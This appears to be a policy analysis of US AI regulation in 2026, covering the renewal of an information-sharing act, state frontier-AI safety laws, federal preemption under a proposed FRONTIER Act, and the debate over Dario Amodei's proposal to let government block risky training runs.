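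Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has held up a long renewal of the program for handling flaws that AI finds. He wants any such renewal to include a ban on government pressure over speech on social media. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, has cosponsored a ten-year renewal.

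When GOLD EAGLE launched, a senior official admitted that "this effort is fundamentally challenged" unless the act is renewed, a remark Protect Democracy quotes in its lawsuit. Protect Democracy also points out that the act protects companies that share information but does not authorize the clearinghouse. If the act expired, GOLD EAGLE could legally stay open, but cautious companies might stop sending it reports.

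The evidence from the year of short extensions is less alarming than the official's remark. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share. GOLD EAGLE is new and has to recruit such organizations, so the uncertainty may hurt it more than it would an established alliance.

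Daniel also thinks Congress should update the act's definitions to cover things like distillation attacks. He would first renew the current text for a few years to give Congress time to do this. Trump could encourage companies to report such attacks, but he could not protect them from lawsuits if the act did not cover what they shared.

### State laws that bind developers

State legislatures have imposed duties that federal orders have not. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models. Like the FRONTIER Act, they cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum describes several differences.

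| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for a repeat | $3 million for a repeat |
| Independent audit required | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. The Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June. By late July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed the Illinois measure among the state statutes that the FRONTIER Act would replace.

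Developers can legally decline Trump's voluntary review, but California can fine them for failing to publish a framework. The state laws still don't replace federal testing, because they mostly require companies to disclose their own work, and no state has the NSA's knowledge of hacking or the Energy Department's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

#### Why an order cannot override them

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but not executive orders. An order can override a state law only when it carries out a statute or constitutional power that has that effect. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to reopen the cases of 51 Mexican nationals, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas could refuse, because neither Congress nor an enforceable treaty had given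 the president power to displace the state's rules. Bush was acting in foreign affairs, where presidents usually have more freedom than in regulating companies at home.

Trump tested these limits with his December 2025 order on state AI laws. He threatened to withhold broadband money from some states and told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also asked his advisers to recommend a federal statute that would override conflicting state laws, which the order could not do itself.

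The task force still needs a legal argument that a judge would accept without the order, and it could base one on the Constitution. It could argue that a state law burdens trade between states too heavily, but the Supreme Court took a narrow view of that argument in 2023 when it upheld California's rules on pork from out-of-state farms. It could also argue that forcing developers to publish safety reports violates the First Amendment.

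In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Trump wanted. The vote did not forbid the president to challenge individual laws in court, but it would weaken any claim that an order could suspend them all, much as the 1947 vote against emergency seizures weakened Truman's case.

The order did not have the effect of a federal ban on state legislation either. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that December, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 the following spring. The threat of losing money may have influenced other states.

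#### What a federal law would change

The FRONTIER Act would bar states, as the order could not, from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The bill sets no end date, whereas the June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. States would remain free to regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

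The word "new" could cause lawsuits, because California might argue that its existing law imposes nothing new and therefore survives. Trahan's office says the clause targets the three state laws by name, but a court would give more weight to the text than to a sponsor's summary.

A company could also stop following California's framework rules before the federal ones applied to it, because the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal frameworks. Congress could prevent this by letting the state duties continue until the federal ones begin.

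In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. The power to sue would be valuable if a future administration lost interest in enforcing those rules, because a president can tell federal lawyers not to pursue a company but has no such authority over state attorneys general.

### The dispute over blocking risky training

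Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much stronger federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

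These proposals would cover training and internal use, which Trump's voluntary review largely does not. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend either, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's plan appears to let officials act before a danger is imminent. No existing statute clearly gives a president that power, so Congress would almost certainly have to grant it.

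Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for a regulator serving the companies it is supposed to control, often by adopting rules that keep out their competitors. There are good grounds for the suspicion, since Anthropic could afford permanent evaluators and long reviews more easily than a startup could, and its staff would know more about its models than most officials would. The company also helped edit the secret review framework.

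But the rules would heavily burden Anthropic too. A wait of up to 90 days before using a stronger model for research would hurt a company that is ahead the most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up. Congress could also exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does for its most expensive duties. A plan that benefits Anthropic could still make other people safer, so the charge of capture is more a reason to examine the details than to reject the plan.

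The most important details are who may block a training run, on what evidence, and how quickly a developer can appeal. If the standard for blocking a run were vague, a company with friends in the government could have a rival's project stopped. Published criteria and a prompt hearing before a judge would make that harder.

Sacks's objection should be weighed against what the government already does without such a law. He helped keep a licensing requirement out of the June order, yet he defended the export controls on Fable 5, which officials imposed through a private letter. Large, well-connected companies can influence such decisions at least as easily as they can influence a published rule. A narrow statute with a right of appeal would probably reduce the risk of capture, but one that let officials block training whenever they were worried could increase it.
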